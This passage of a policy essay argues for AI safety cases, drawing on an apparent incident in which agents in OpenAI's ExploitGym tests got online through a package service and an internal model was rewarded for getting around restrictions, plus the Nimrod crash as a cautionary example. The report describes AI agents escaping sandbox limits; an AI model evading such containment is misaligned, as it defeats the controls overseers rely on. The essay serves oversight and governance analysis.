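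Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for its ExploitGym tests that relied on the package service to keep agents off the internet. Agents had used that service to get online by 26 May, so the safety case would have been wrong more than six weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had a rule to suspend work when an assumption failed, it would have had to stop the tests or find a better argument. This would have helped only if the people responsible for the safety case had heard what the team saw in May. The leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about it.

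In September, OpenAI proposed safety documentation during training, which is a sensible time for it. The internal model learned some of the behaviour behind the attack during training, where it was sometimes rewarded for getting around restrictions. A review before release would have come too late, or not happened at all, because OpenAI never intended to release the model. However, OpenAI presented full safety cases as an aspiration, so a developer could follow the proposal with much weaker documentation.

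Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the crash. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. AI developers can't point to decades of safe operation, but they have a different reason to assume their model is safe, because they want to sell it or continue an expensive training run. A regulator could counter this by paying a separate team to look for reasons why the case is wrong, and by refusing permission until the developer has answered them.
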